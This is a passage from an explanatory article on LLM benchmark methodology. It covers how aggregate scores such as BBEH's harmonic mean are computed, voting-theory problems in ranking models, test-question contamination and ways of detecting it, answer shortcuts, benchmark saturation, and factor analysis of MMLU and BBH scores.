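The second figure is the micro average. According to the published task scores, the model answered about 1,082 of the 4,520 questions correctly, or 23.9%. The macro average is almost the same, 24.4%, because all but one of the 23 tasks have 200 questions.

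The 9.8% is an adjusted harmonic mean. An ordinary harmonic mean would be zero for any model that scored zero on even one task, so Kazemi and colleagues first add 1 percentage point to every task score. They do not subtract it afterwards, so a model with no correct answers would score 1%.

The harmonic mean is meant to reward models that reason well across all tasks, since an ordinary average can look good even when a model fails on several of them. But it also makes the score depend heavily on a few answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered one of 200 questions correctly in Temporal Sequences and three of 200 in Object Properties, and these two tasks account for about 45% of the sum of reciprocals that determines its score. One more correct answer in Temporal Sequences would have raised the overall score from 9.8% to 10.5%, and one fewer would have lowered it to 8.6%. One answer changes the micro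 average by about 0.02 percentage points.

The choice of mean also changes the ranking. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, got about 35% of all the questions right, far more than Gemini 2.0 Flash. But its harmonic mean was only 6.8%, lower than those of Gemini 2.0 Flash and the smaller Flash-Lite, because it scored zero on both Temporal Sequences and Object Properties. With four correct answers in each of those tasks, R1 would have scored 11.3% and overtaken both. OpenAI's o3-mini had a harmonic mean of 44.8%, much closer to the 54.2% of all questions it got right, because its lowest task score was 16%.

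Readers also need the score for random guessing, averaged the same way as the model's score. On BBEH, Gemini 2.0 Flash's harmonic mean of 9.8% is about four times the 2.4% for guessing, and its micro average is almost three times the 8.4% for guessing. Kazemi and colleagues cite the 8.4% in their text, but comparing it with 9.8% mixes two kinds of average and makes the model look as if it has almost no ability.

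The sampling error also differs, at about 0.6 points for the 23.9% score and roughly 1.1 points for the 9.8% score, which is much larger in proportion. Both estimates assume that the 23 tasks are fixed and only the questions could have been different. A claim about reasoning in general has to allow for other tasks too. Gemini 2.0 Flash's task scores range from 0.5% to 59.5%, and if the 23 tasks were a random sample of all reasoning tasks, the standard error of its macro average would be about 3.8 points. The tasks were not a random sample, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that adding more questions to the same tasks would do little to make a claim about general reasoning more precise.

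### Tasks as voters

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare combining task results to holding an election in which tasks are the voters and models are the candidates. They call a benchmark cardinal if it averages scores, as MMLU and BIG-bench do, and ordinal if it uses only the order of the models on each task, as HELM does with win rates.

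An ordinal benchmark can change the order of two models when a third one joins. Zhang and Hardt illustrate this with nine tasks and four models:

| Number of tasks | Order of the models, best first |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1, 2, 4, 3 |
| 3 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 2 | 3, 1, 2, 4 |

Zhang and Hardt's example begins with Models 1, 2 and 3 and adds Model 4 later. Model 1 beats Model 2 on six tasks and Model 3 on four, for 10 wins. Model 2 beats Model 1 on three tasks and Model 3 on seven, also for 10 wins, while Model 3 has only 7. They divide each model's wins by the number of tasks times the number of models, here 9 × 3, so Models 1 and 2 tie with a win rate of 10/27.

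When Model 4 is added, Model 1 beats it on six tasks and Model 2 beats it on all nine. The win rates become 16/36 for Model 1 and 19/36 for Model 2. (The paper prints 17/36 for Model 1, but the rankings give 16/36.) Model 2 is now ahead, although the order of Models 1 and 2 hasn't changed on any task.

Here the new model breaks a tie rather than reversing an order. But the same nine tasks do produce a reversal if the comparison starts with only Models 1 and 2. Model 1 leads that comparison by 6 wins to 3. Adding Model 3 ties them at 10 wins each, and adding Model 4 puts Model 2 ahead by 19 to 16.

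Counting only head-to-head results would prevent this, because a third model cannot affect whether Model 1 beats Model 2 on most tasks. But in this example Model 1 beats Model 2 by 6 tasks to 3, Model 2 beats Model 3 by 7 to 2, and Model 3 beats Model 1 by 5 to 4, so the results form a cycle and do not produce a ranking.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that every voting rule has some problem of this kind. Applied to benchmarks with at least three tasks and three models, his theorem concerns rules that turn any possible set of task rankings into one overall ranking. No such rule can meet three further conditions at once:

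- If every task ranks one model above another, the overall ranking does too.
- No single task always determines the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two.

Win rates fail the last condition. The theorem doesn't cover average scores, because they use the size of the differences between models as well as their order. Adding a model leaves every other model's average unchanged. But averaging assumes that a point on one task is worth the same as a point on another, which is hard to defend when some tasks are much easier to improve on than others.

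Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022), in *Vote'n'Rank*, measured how often the problem occurs with real results. They took 30 systems from the GLUE leaderboard, started with two chosen at random, added the others one at a time, and counted how often a new system changed the order of those already included. Over 50 runs, the order changed on average about 8 times per run with the Borda count, which always ranks models in the same order as the win rate, and about 3 times per run with a rule based on head-to-head majorities. It never changed with average scores.

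The voting rule also affected how many systems ranked above people. On GLUE, the human baseline rose by up to 13 places when Rofin and colleagues replaced the average with another rule. Two of the rules put people second, because people had the best score on several tasks. The best system stayed first under every rule in that comparison.

### Diversity and sensitivity

Arrow's theorem shows that problems are possible but not how serious they are in practice. Zhang and Hardt therefore measured two properties of existing benchmarks, diversity and sensitivity. Diversity is how much the order of the models differs between tasks, from 0 if the order is always the same to 1 if the rankings have nothing in common. In the nine-task example with three models, it is about 0.96. Sensitivity is how much the overall ranking can change after alterations that Zhang and Hardt consider irrelevant.

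The irrelevant change is adding weaker models for ordinal benchmarks, and replacing part of a task's answer key with random answers for cardinal ones. Replacing part of the key brings all the models' scores on the task closer to chance but should not change their order. Suppose Model A scores 80% and 60% on two four-option tasks, and Model B scores 70% and 66%. A leads on average by 70% to 68%. If half the answers in the first task's key become random, the scores on it fall to about 52.5% and 47.5%. B now leads by 56.75% to 56.25%, because differences on the first task count half as much as before.

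Zhang and Hardt used an algorithm to search for the combination of random answers that changes the ranking most. They measured the change both as the share of all pairs of models that switch order and as the largest move by any one model, divided by the maximum possible move.

| Benchmark | Diversity | Share of pairs that switch | Largest move |
|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
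| GLUE | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

Across the cardinal benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when sensitivity was measured by the share of pairs and 0.77 when it was measured by the largest move. For eleven ordinal benchmarks, most of which test image generators, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. Zhang and Hardt conclude that the more varied a benchmark is, the less stable its ranking is.

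A strong correlation partly follows from the arithmetic. If every task ranks the models in the same order, changing how much each task counts can't alter the overall ranking. The more the tasks disagree, the more such changes matter. The charts also include two artificial benchmarks, one with identical tasks and one with random scores, whose extreme values strengthen any correlation that includes them.

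It is also debatable whether the changes to the answer key are irrelevant. The algorithm could leave as little as 1% of a task's key intact, which gives that task about a hundredth of its original influence, and someone might reasonably want a task with a mostly random key to count for less. The results are best read as a measure of how much a ranking depends on task weights, which is still useful because organisers rarely have a strong reason to choose one set of weights over another. Even when at least half of every key stayed intact, 13% of pairs of models on the Open LLM Leaderboard could switch order.

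Zhang and Hardt show MMLU and BBH, two of their seven cardinal benchmarks, only as points on a chart. The documentation for BenchBench, their software for measuring diversity and sensitivity, does not list the values either. Exact values would not be enough to tell which benchmark has more varied questions, because diversity also depends on which models are tested. Zhang and Hardt used the 100 highest-scoring models on one leaderboard for MMLU and 107 models from another for BBH. When models are close in ability, sampling error in subjects with only 100 questions is enough to change their order, which makes the models' relative abilities seem to differ by subject.

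Rankings may also disagree because models are unevenly prepared. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) reports that released models are better prepared for some tests than for others, and that giving them all the same training before each test makes the rankings more consistent.

Zhang and Hardt did not test the full BIG-bench. Its organisers asked for tasks that differed from existing ones, so its overall ranking may well depend strongly on how much each task counts, but this is a guess. Low diversity also has a drawback. Zhang and Hardt also tried to reproduce each benchmark's ranking from one to six of its tasks. They generally needed fewer when diversity was low, which suggests that many of the other tasks added little to the ranking.

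### Combining accuracy with speed and length

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, respond that Arrow's theorem assumes too little about benchmarks. The theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, but real rankings often have patterns, and some of these patterns make majority voting reliable. Their study used HELM's MMLU results and treated metrics, not tasks, as the voters. These metrics include accuracy, the time each model took and the length of its output.

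Gordienko and colleagues first confirmed that the problems are common. In 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects, they found at least one set of three metrics on which three models form a cycle, with each model losing to another on two of the three metrics. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 was more accurate than Qwen1.5 and gave shorter answers, Qwen1.5 was more accurate and faster than GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 was faster than GPT-4 and gave shorter answers.

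Averaging each model's rank on the three metrics avoids cycles but lets new models change the order of existing ones. In high-school world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked third among 15 models and GPT-3.5 ranked fifth. The team then added a Llama 2 model that was less accurate than all of them. It was faster than Claude but slower than GPT-3.5, so it lowered Claude's speed rank but not GPT-3.5's. Claude fell to fifth overall and GPT-3.5 rose to fourth. The team found similar reversals in 44 of the 57 subjects.

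These problems disappear when the rankings have one of three structures:

- **Single-peaked:** the models fit on a line, such as from smallest to largest, so that each metric has a favourite and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction.
- **Group-separable:** any set of models splits into two groups, and each metric ranks one group entirely above the other, though metrics may differ on which group is better.
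- **Distance-restricted:** any two metrics disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

With an odd number of metrics, each structure guarantees that majority voting gives a consistent ranking in which the order of any two models does not depend on a third. This does not contradict Arrow's theorem, because the rule no longer has to work for every possible set of rankings.

Gordienko and colleagues checked 3,486 combinations of models and metrics. In 46.5% of them, at least one of the structures held in all 57 subjects. Rankings were single-peaked in every subject for 99% of combinations when all the metrics measured accuracy, but for only 33% when the metrics included time or length.

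The 99% figure is less impressive than it seems because the four accuracy metrics rank models almost identically. All four are versions of exact match and differ mainly in how much extra text or formatting they allow. As with Zhang and Hardt's benchmarks, the combined ranking is stable because the individual rankings hardly differ. The sets of models were also small. With three metrics, the rankings in a subject were single-peaked 93% of the time for three models but only 23% of the time for nine. Single-peaked rankings were also less common with more metrics, so they would probably be much rarer in a benchmark that combines rankings from dozens of tasks.

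Majority voting can produce a consistent ranking that still isn't sensible. On MMLU's questions about human aging, it ranked GPT-3.5 above a version of GPT-4 that was more than 9 points more accurate. GPT-3.5 won on the other two metrics because it was about a tenth of a second faster and its answers to 223 questions were three characters shorter in total. Majority voting counts this difference in length as heavily as the difference in accuracy. Gordienko and colleagues note that users can give accuracy more votes, but then they have to choose the weights themselves.

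The team also drew new samples from each subject's questions to test whether the results held. Where majority voting across accuracy, time and length had originally ranked the models consistently, the whole ranking stayed the same in about 76% of samples, and the winner still beat every other model in 87%.

When the majorities form a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend first checking whether one model still beats all the others. If none does, they suggest reporting a shortlist, the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. Users can then choose from the shortlist based on their needs, for example by taking the most accurate model.

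## Leaked questions, shortcuts and scores near the ceiling

A precise score can still mislead if the model saw the questions during training, or if it can find the answers without the skill the test is supposed to measure. Both problems tend to get worse as a benchmark ages. They also make it harder to interpret the near-perfect scores the best models eventually reach.

### How questions get into training data

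Developers get much of their pretraining text by copying large parts of the web, which can include test questions. These questions can come from the benchmark's own files, copies that other people post, or blog posts and teaching materials that discuss them. Developers may also fine-tune on similar questions, sometimes to raise a score.

MMLU's questions were online before the benchmark existed. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that most came from PDFs or websites with the questions and answers on separate pages, so a model was less likely to learn them together. The benchmark's release weakened this protection, because its files put each question next to its answer.

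BIG-bench's contributors wrote new tasks, but this protected the benchmark from leaks only until the organisers published the tasks in an open repository. Developers could then easily copy them into training data along with other public code.

The same thing happened to SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in open-source software. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model the company tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

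How much a leak helps a model depends on what leaked. *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes leaks of the question alone from those that include the answer. In one of its MMLU examples, text in the training data of Meta's Llama models matches the test question almost completely. In another, the matching page contains the question but neither the options nor the answer. A leak of the question alone is less serious, though training on the question may still help the model.

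### MMLU's original memorisation check

Hendrycks and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-3 had memorised their questions. A model gives high probability to text it has memorised, so they compared GPT-3's accuracy in each subject with the average log-probability it gave to that subject's questions, without the answers. If memorisation had raised the scores, accuracy should have been highest in the subjects with the most predictable questions.

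They found the opposite. The correlation was −0.43 without solved examples in the prompt and −0.56 with them. They concluded that GPT-3 had not memorised the exact questions.

The check could have detected a leak of a whole subject's questions, but not a leak of a few questions from each subject. Suppose the average log-probability per token is −3 for new questions and −0.5 for memorised ones, and a model has memorised 10 of a subject's 100 questions. The subject's average rises only from −3 to −2.75, which is easy to miss among 57 subjects that differ in style and vocabulary. If the model also remembers the answers to those 10 questions, an accuracy of 40% on the subject would rise to 46%.

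Comparing subjects can also mislead because some may have formulaic questions that are easy to predict but hard to answer, which would produce a negative correlation even if memorisation had helped. The check also could not detect answers learned from reworded copies. It covered only GPT-3, so it provides no evidence about models trained after MMLU's release.

### Searching the training data

Developers can search their own training data for test questions. For its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from each question, chose three random strings of 50 characters, and counted the question as contaminated if any of the three appeared in the pretraining data. By this measure, about 0.6% of MMLU had leaked.

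OpenAI acknowledges that this search misses a question if the copy differs slightly. It can also wrongly flag questions, because it ignores the answers and sometimes the answer options. OpenAI did not check the much smaller dataset it used for later training with human feedback, but thought leaks there were unlikely.

Other searches have found far more overlap. According to *An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models*, the developers of Llama 2 reported that over 16% of MMLU's questions were contaminated. This figure could be higher than GPT-4's because the data differed or because a match was defined differently, so the comparison doesn't show that OpenAI filtered its data better.

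Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*, built a search engine for two large public collections of training text, the Pile and C4. Volunteers compared 100 questions from seven benchmarks, including MMLU, with the retrieved passages and judged whether they meant the same thing. They classed 23 questions as contaminated. The team also found leaks that a search for matching strings of words had missed.

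### Guessing a hidden option

Outsiders cannot search the training data of a closed model, so Deng and colleagues devised a test that needs only the model's answers. They showed the model an MMLU question with one of the wrong options hidden and asked for the missing text. One question asks which option is not a nonstate actor that threatens the United States. The correct answer is China, and ChatGPT filled in the hidden option, "Drug traffickers", exactly.

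Most questions could have many different wrong options, so reproducing the hidden one exactly suggests that the model has seen the original question. To make guessing harder, the team removed questions that had mathematical symbols, very similar options, or options such as "true" and "false". GPT-4 still reproduced the hidden option in 57% of cases and ChatGPT in 52%.

Two further results suggest that these models had seen MMLU. When the team fine-tuned ChatGPT on MMLU's test questions, its rate rose to nearly 100%, so the method can detect leaks. On five other benchmarks, neither model exceeded 12%. That comparison is imperfect because some of them have long options that are hard to reproduce word for word.

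We can't tell from either result how often a model that had never seen MMLU would guess the hidden option. Exam writers often choose predictable wrong answers, and a model trained on the subject may generate the same ones. Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B scored only 0% and 1%, but these low scores don't prove that their training data excluded MMLU. Deng and colleagues found that most of the open models they tried tended to give the correct answer instead of the hidden wrong one, whatever the instructions.

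*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) repeated the test on six newer models with 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. The models reproduced the hidden option exactly in 14.2% of cases on average, ranging from 0% for DeepSeek R1 to 21.4% for Qwen3-235B. The prompts and questions differed from those used in 2023, so the lower rate does not show that leakage has decreased.

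Reddy M and Karmakar give more prominence to a figure of 72.5%, which they interpret as the share of questions that models have memorised. But it also counts responses that share at least half their tokens with the hidden option, and correct guesses of a single word hidden in the question, which can often be guessed from the context. DeepSeek R1 had the highest combined rate, 76.6%, with no exact matches. The researchers attribute this to a special kind of memorisation, but long responses that happen to contain many of the right words would produce the same pattern.

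| Source of the figure | Evidence of a leak | Result for MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | One of three 50-character strings appears in the pretraining data | About 0.6% of questions |
| Llama 2's developers | Overlap with the training data | Over 16% of questions |
| Deng and colleagues, GPT-4 | Exact wording of a hidden wrong option | 57% of the questions left after filtering |
| Reddy M and Karmakar, six models | Exact wording of a hidden wrong option | 14.2% of 513 questions |
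| Reddy M and Karmakar, web search | Overlapping text and the correct answer in search results | 13.8% of 513 questions |

The last figure shows that a question is available online, not that any particular model trained on it. The rates are not interchangeable, and none of them measures how much a score rose.

### How much leaks raise scores

Remembering a leaked question raises a model's score only if the model would otherwise have got it wrong. If a share f of the questions leaked, and the model would have answered a share a of those correctly anyway, the leak can raise its score by at most f(1 − a). If 16% of the questions leaked, the limit is 3.2 points for a model that would have got 80% of them right, and 9.6 points for one that would have got 40%. Leaks can therefore distort comparisons between strong and weak models even if both trained on the same text.

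*An Open Source Data Contamination Report for Large Language Models* compared scores on leaked and clean questions. It found that scores on the leaked questions were up to 14% higher on C-Eval, a Chinese exam benchmark, and up to 7% higher on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, but only slightly higher on MMLU. Such comparisons are hard to interpret because leaked questions may be easier or harder than the others. For example, OpenAI found matches in GPT-4's training data for 39% of the questions on an American law school admission test. When it removed them, GPT-4's estimated score rose from 163 to 169. The leaked questions were probably harder for the model, since a leak is unlikely to have lowered its score.

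Another approach is to change the wording. *MMLU-CF* (2024) introduced a replacement for MMLU with 10,000 test questions, reworded to keep models from answering from memory. GPT-4o scored 73.4% on it, compared with 88.0% on MMLU. The 14.6-point gap is an unreliable estimate of the effect of leaks, because the new questions may also be harder. Separating the two effects would require running both tests on a model that was definitely not trained on MMLU questions.

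Reddy M and Karmakar reworded 100 MMLU questions without changing their subject matter. Average accuracy fell most, from 61.5% to 54.5%, when the questions described key people and things indirectly instead of naming them. But indirect descriptions can make a question harder even for someone who has never seen the original. In another version, simple paraphrasing raised GPT-4o's score by almost 9 points.

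There are also signs of trouble with the scoring. DeepSeek R1 got only 29.2% on the original questions, barely above chance. The average for the original questions is 61.5% when calculated by model but 66.0% when calculated by subject, although the two should be nearly equal. The experiment is weak evidence that models depend on MMLU's exact wording. The paper separately estimates that leaks add about four points to MMLU scores, but it multiplies accuracy by the share of leaked questions and a fixed factor of 0.4 instead of measuring the effect.

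### BIG-bench's marker string

BIG-bench's organisers used a canary string to try to keep their tasks out of training data. The string is a unique sequence of characters meant to appear in every task and in discussions of the benchmark. Developers could search for it and discard any document that contained it. The method fails if developers don't filter their data or if someone copies a task without the string.

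Parts of BIG-bench still ended up in GPT-4's training data. OpenAI discloses in a footnote to its technical report that it included them by accident and discovered this during its contamination check, so it left the benchmark out of the reported results. The footnote does not specify which tasks leaked, so outsiders cannot tell which of GPT-4's results on BIG-bench or BBH to distrust.

*Canary Contamination in GPT-4* (jmason.ie, 2024), which summarises someone else's experiment, reports that GPT-4-base perfectly recalled large portions of the code for 4 of 19 tasks, including simple arithmetic. GPT-4-base is the version of GPT-4 without later training for conversation. A model that remembers the code for a task such as arithmetic may know the format of the questions without knowing the answers, so even this recall does not show how much the score rose.

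*Reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists other models that can reproduce the string, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the later Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Their training data must have included the string, but it could have come from a blog post about the benchmark. Recalling a task's code is much stronger evidence of a leak.

The post also reports that Google chooses not to filter by canary string. A commenter with direct knowledge of Gemini explains that the company removes text containing benchmark questions, whether or not the string is present. This can catch copies without the string, but only if the filter can match the questions. Filtering by the string is an easy way to remove documents that no one has matched to a benchmark, so using both methods would be safer.

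### Shortcuts

A model can also do well on questions it has never seen by using a shortcut, a pattern that leads to the right answer without the intended reasoning. Kazemi and colleagues found one in BBH's geometric shapes task. Each question gives drawing commands with coordinates and asks which shape they produce. The command L draws a straight line, and whenever a question had three L commands, the answer was "triangle".

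The task is supposed to test whether a model can work out a shape from its coordinates. Three lines can make a zigzag or fail to meet instead of forming a triangle, but the BBH questions included no such cases, so a model could count the letter L and ignore the coordinates. Keeping the questions secret would not have prevented this, because the same rule works on any new questions written in the same way.

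Exam questions have shortcuts too. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to choose among MMLU's options without seeing the questions, and showed that the options alone contain useful clues. *Does Question Really Matter?* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models without such training. The best known example, Qwen2-72B, chose the right option on MMLU 48.8% of the time without seeing the question.

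To find out why, Cao and colleagues first shuffled the options, which made almost no difference. They then kept each correct answer but swapped the wrong options for those of other questions in the same subject, and Qwen2-72B's score fell to 35.3%. They conclude that leaks are the main cause, because the model seems to recognise the original set of options.

The drop may also come from the loss of clues in the wrong options. These options usually relate to the correct one, for example by changing one detail of it, and a model can use such relationships to find the answer. Replacing the wrong options removes these clues as well as any memorised combination.

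Cao and colleagues tested leaks more directly by training Llama 2 7B on the test questions from 15 MMLU subjects. When the model was tested without the questions, its accuracy in those subjects rose from 30.8% to 63.1%. In 15 other subjects, it rose from 27.7% to 36.5%. The first increase shows that leaks can produce high scores even when the questions are hidden during testing. The second suggests that the model also learned general clues about how examiners write options, so a high score without the questions does not prove that a particular question leaked.

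### Building a harder BBH

Kazemi and colleagues built BBEH because BBH had become too easy. Each new task replaces a BBH task and requires similar skills. The new geometric task mixes several shapes with commands that belong to none of them. The new word-sorting task includes questions with a slightly altered alphabet, so models cannot rely on the usual order. On average, BBEH's questions are about six times as long as BBH's, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's responses to them were about seven times as long.

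The team judged difficulty with two Google models, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an experimental Gemini model trained for longer reasoning. If either model scored 70% or more on a task, the team revised or replaced the task and tested the models again, until both scored below 70%.

In BBH's Boolean expressions task, for example, a typical question is whether "(not True) or False" is true. The team first wrote much longer expressions, but the reference model still did well because it turned each one into a line of Python code. They then replaced some of the terms with statements such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa", which Python cannot evaluate. Using Python is a shortcut if the test is meant to show whether a model can follow logical steps by itself, but it is welcome if only the right answer matters.

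Several of BBEH's tasks come from earlier public datasets, including questions about sports, cartoon captions and sarcastic Reddit posts. Some of its material may therefore have been in training data before BBEH existed, as MMLU's was.

### Choosing questions that particular models fail

Selecting questions that certain models get wrong puts those models at a disadvantage. Suppose Models A and B can each solve half of 1,000 questions, and whether A can solve a question has no bearing on whether B can. If the organisers keep only the questions that A fails, A scores 0% and B about 50%, although they are equally capable.

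BBEH's method was much milder, because the team revised whole tasks and accepted any score below 70%. Kazemi and colleagues still warn that comparisons between the reference models and others may be unfair. They add that the choice of reference models affects the kind of difficulty a benchmark contains. For example, if the reference model had not used Python, the team might have settled for longer Boolean expressions, which models that use Python could have solved easily.

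BBEH was also hard for most other companies' models. According to the published task scores, OpenAI's o3-mini exceeded 70% on five of the 23 tasks (the paper's text counts four) and DeepSeek R1 on three, while no other model in the comparison exceeded 70% on any. These results do not show that the ranking is fair. The Gemini reasoning model still outscored R1, 20.2% to 6.8%, on BBEH's overall measure, a harmonic mean, and it might have scored higher still if the team had used a competitor's model to set the difficulty.

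Kazemi and colleagues expect the unfairness to disappear when newer versions replace the reference models. This is probably only partly true, since a developer's new model may share weaknesses with the old one. Using reference models from several companies would spread the disadvantage more evenly.

HLE's filter was harsher because it removed individual questions that the leading models of the time could answer. This is partly why those models started with very low scores. A later model of the same ability could have scored higher because the organisers had not removed the questions it could answer, so the early rise in HLE scores may overstate progress.

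### From 43.9% on MMLU to 74.2% on HLE

Hendrycks and colleagues expected MMLU to be "an enduring and informative goalpost". By March 2023, GPT-4 had scored 86.4% on it, just over three points below the team's estimate for human experts.

| Date | Benchmark | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | MMLU | GPT-3 | 43.9% |
| March 2023 | MMLU | GPT-4 | 86.4% |
| 2024 | MMLU | GPT-4o, with reasoning | 88.7% |
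| Early 2025 | BBH | Best models | Above 90% |
| Early 2025 | BBEH | o3-mini | 54.2% |
| Early 2025 | HLE | Best model | 8% |
| October 2026 | HLE-Diamond | Claude Opus 5.5 | 68% |
| November 2026 | HLE | Claude Fable 5.2, with tools | 74.2% |

Leading models now score above 90% on MMLU. Errors in the answer key limit scores to about 94% in practice, so GPT-4 was only 7.6 points below the limit, and a model at 90% has closed almost half of that gap. The slower rise in scores since 2023 therefore does not mean that models have been improving slowly. A score well above 94% would raise suspicions of a leak, since a model would have to give many of the key's wrong answers to reach it.

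In 2022, models trailed the average human rater on BBH, but by early 2025 they scored above 90%. Kazemi and colleagues observe that developers then stopped including it in their reports on new models. Because of the "triangle" rule and the many tasks with only two options, some of the rise in scores may not reflect better reasoning, but the rise is so large that shortcuts probably don't explain most of it.

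The BBEH result is nearly two years old, so it shows only that the replacement was difficult when it came out.

Scores on HLE have risen fastest. The best model scored 8% in early 2025, and Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Some of this increase comes from the tools, which can include web search and running code. Web search also creates a new kind of leak, because a model might find a published question and its answer during the test. Still, the 66-point rise is far too large to be explained mostly by the choice of tools or corrections to the answer key.

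In Artificial Analysis's tests of October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68% on HLE-Diamond and GPT-6 Astra scored 64%. Without a question-by-question comparison, this gap is slightly less than two standard errors, so the test did not clearly separate the two models even though neither was close to the maximum. Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 80.2%, so HLE-Diamond may not remain difficult for long either.

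### Private test sets, generated questions and regular replacement

Organisers can keep some questions private, as HLE's organisers do, but then outsiders cannot check the private answer key for mistakes. People were able to find MMLU's errors because its questions were public. Organisers who test a closed model also have to send their questions to the company that runs it, so they depend on its promise not to keep them.

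A program or a language model can generate new questions as needed. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) describes a system that generates them for machine learning and finance. In a version of the hidden-option test, three models guessed far fewer options on the generated questions than on MMLU-Pro's machine learning questions and two existing finance benchmarks.

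This result suggests that the questions are new but does not show that they are good. Language models can write incorrect answers, and the wrong options they write can be easy to recognise, as Chandak and colleagues found with MMLU-Pro. Such clues are difficult to remove. *New paper it is time to move on from MCQs for LLM*, a summary of their work, reports that earlier attempts to fix two other benchmarks made the problem worse.

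Programs are more dependable for generating the kind of puzzle common in BIG-bench, because they can calculate the answers. But if every puzzle follows the same template, models can learn the template. A program that produced thousands of new shapes for BBH's geometric task would have preserved the "triangle" shortcut unless someone also changed the rules for drawing the shapes.

Regular replacement deals with both leaks and saturation, and it lets organisers remove shortcuts they have discovered. However, as with HLE-Rolling, scores from different editions are hard to compare. Organisers can address this by keeping some old private questions in each new edition and using them to estimate how much harder or easier the rest have become. This is simpler for tests with many short questions of the same type, such as MMLU, than for BIG-bench, where replacing a task may change the skill that the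 test measures.

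## Whether the two kinds of benchmark measure different abilities

Models with high MMLU scores nearly always have high BBH scores too, even though people often describe MMLU as a test of knowledge and BBH as a test of reasoning. Either both tests measure much the same ability, or developers have tended to improve several separate abilities at once.

### What the questions require

MMLU covers 57 school and professional subjects, from elementary mathematics to law. BBH does not follow a syllabus, but Kazemi and colleagues studied its 23 tasks and listed eleven skills needed for them. Five involve understanding time, space and geometry, causes, humour, and everyday common sense. The other six are logical deduction, reasoning about real-world entities and events, using knowledge of language, counting and filtering, working with data structures and algorithms, and arithmetic. They made this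 list more than two years after BBH appeared, so it did not guide the choice of tasks.

MMLU and BBH overlap in the abilities they test. MMLU's problem about daps and yaps requires no outside knowledge, and its formal logic questions test deduction. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) classes MMLU's European and US history questions as reading comprehension because they come with long passages. BBH's tasks about films and sport are hard for a model that doesn't know the films or the athletes.

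Still, the balance differs, as the effect of written reasoning suggests. Reasoning before answering barely helped GPT-4o on MMLU and lowered Llama 3 8B's score. GPT-4o was already close to MMLU's practical limit, but the smaller model had plenty of room to improve. BBH's tasks, by contrast, are ones that models could not solve by answering directly but handled better with written reasoning, according to Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*

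### A model with one general ability

Psychologists have long used factor models to find out whether different tests measure the same thing. The simplest version has one factor, a general ability that affects every score:

score = task constant + loading × general ability + error

The task constant is the score of an average model, so it is high for easy tasks. Each language model has one value for general ability across all tasks. The loading is how strongly a task's scores depend on that ability, and the error covers everything else that affects the scores, including skills that only that task requires. Suppose two tasks both have a constant of 60, and their loadings are 15 and 2. A model whose ability is one unit above average should score about 75 on the first and 62 on the second.

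Researchers usually rescale the scores so that every task has the same spread. A task's loading is then its correlation with the general ability, and the square of the loading is the share of the task's variance that the ability explains. The correlation between two tasks should equal the product of their loadings. For example, two tasks with loadings of 0.9 should correlate at 0.81, while tasks with loadings of 0.9 and 0.3 should correlate at 0.27.

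A task with a high loading ranks models much as the other tasks do, so it adds little new information. A low loading is harder to interpret, because the task may measure a separate ability, or it may have too few questions, a faulty answer key, or questions so easy that all the models score about the same.

One factor can't explain every pattern of scores. Suppose two knowledge tests correlate with each other at 0.81, and so do two reasoning tests, but each knowledge test correlates with each reasoning test at only 0.5. No set of four loadings on a single factor produces these correlations, so the model would need at least two factors. To test whether MMLU and BBH measure different abilities, one would look for this pattern.

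Even if a single general factor fit the scores perfectly, that would not show that models have a single faculty of intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes the statistical pattern, in which all the scores rise together, from the claim that one mechanism causes it. Models train on much of the same text, and newer models tend to be better at everything. Either fact could produce a strong general factor.

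### How closely the scores agree

Krakauer collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. MMLU and BBH correlated at 0.96, among the highest of any pair, and so did BBH and the GSM8K word problems. The average correlation across eight benchmarks was 0.82. The lowest was 0.42, between competition mathematics and WinoGrande, a test of resolving ambiguous words in a sentence.

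The 0.96 correlation is less certain than it looks, because more than half of the scores in the collection were missing and Krakauer accepted any pair of benchmarks with at least five models in common. If the correlation was calculated from only five models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to almost 1.

Larger studies have also found a strong general factor. Ilić and Gignac analysed 591 models from a public leaderboard, using 12 tests they built mostly from MMLU subjects. All the correlations were positive, averaging 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of human abilities. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance, with every loading above 0.76.

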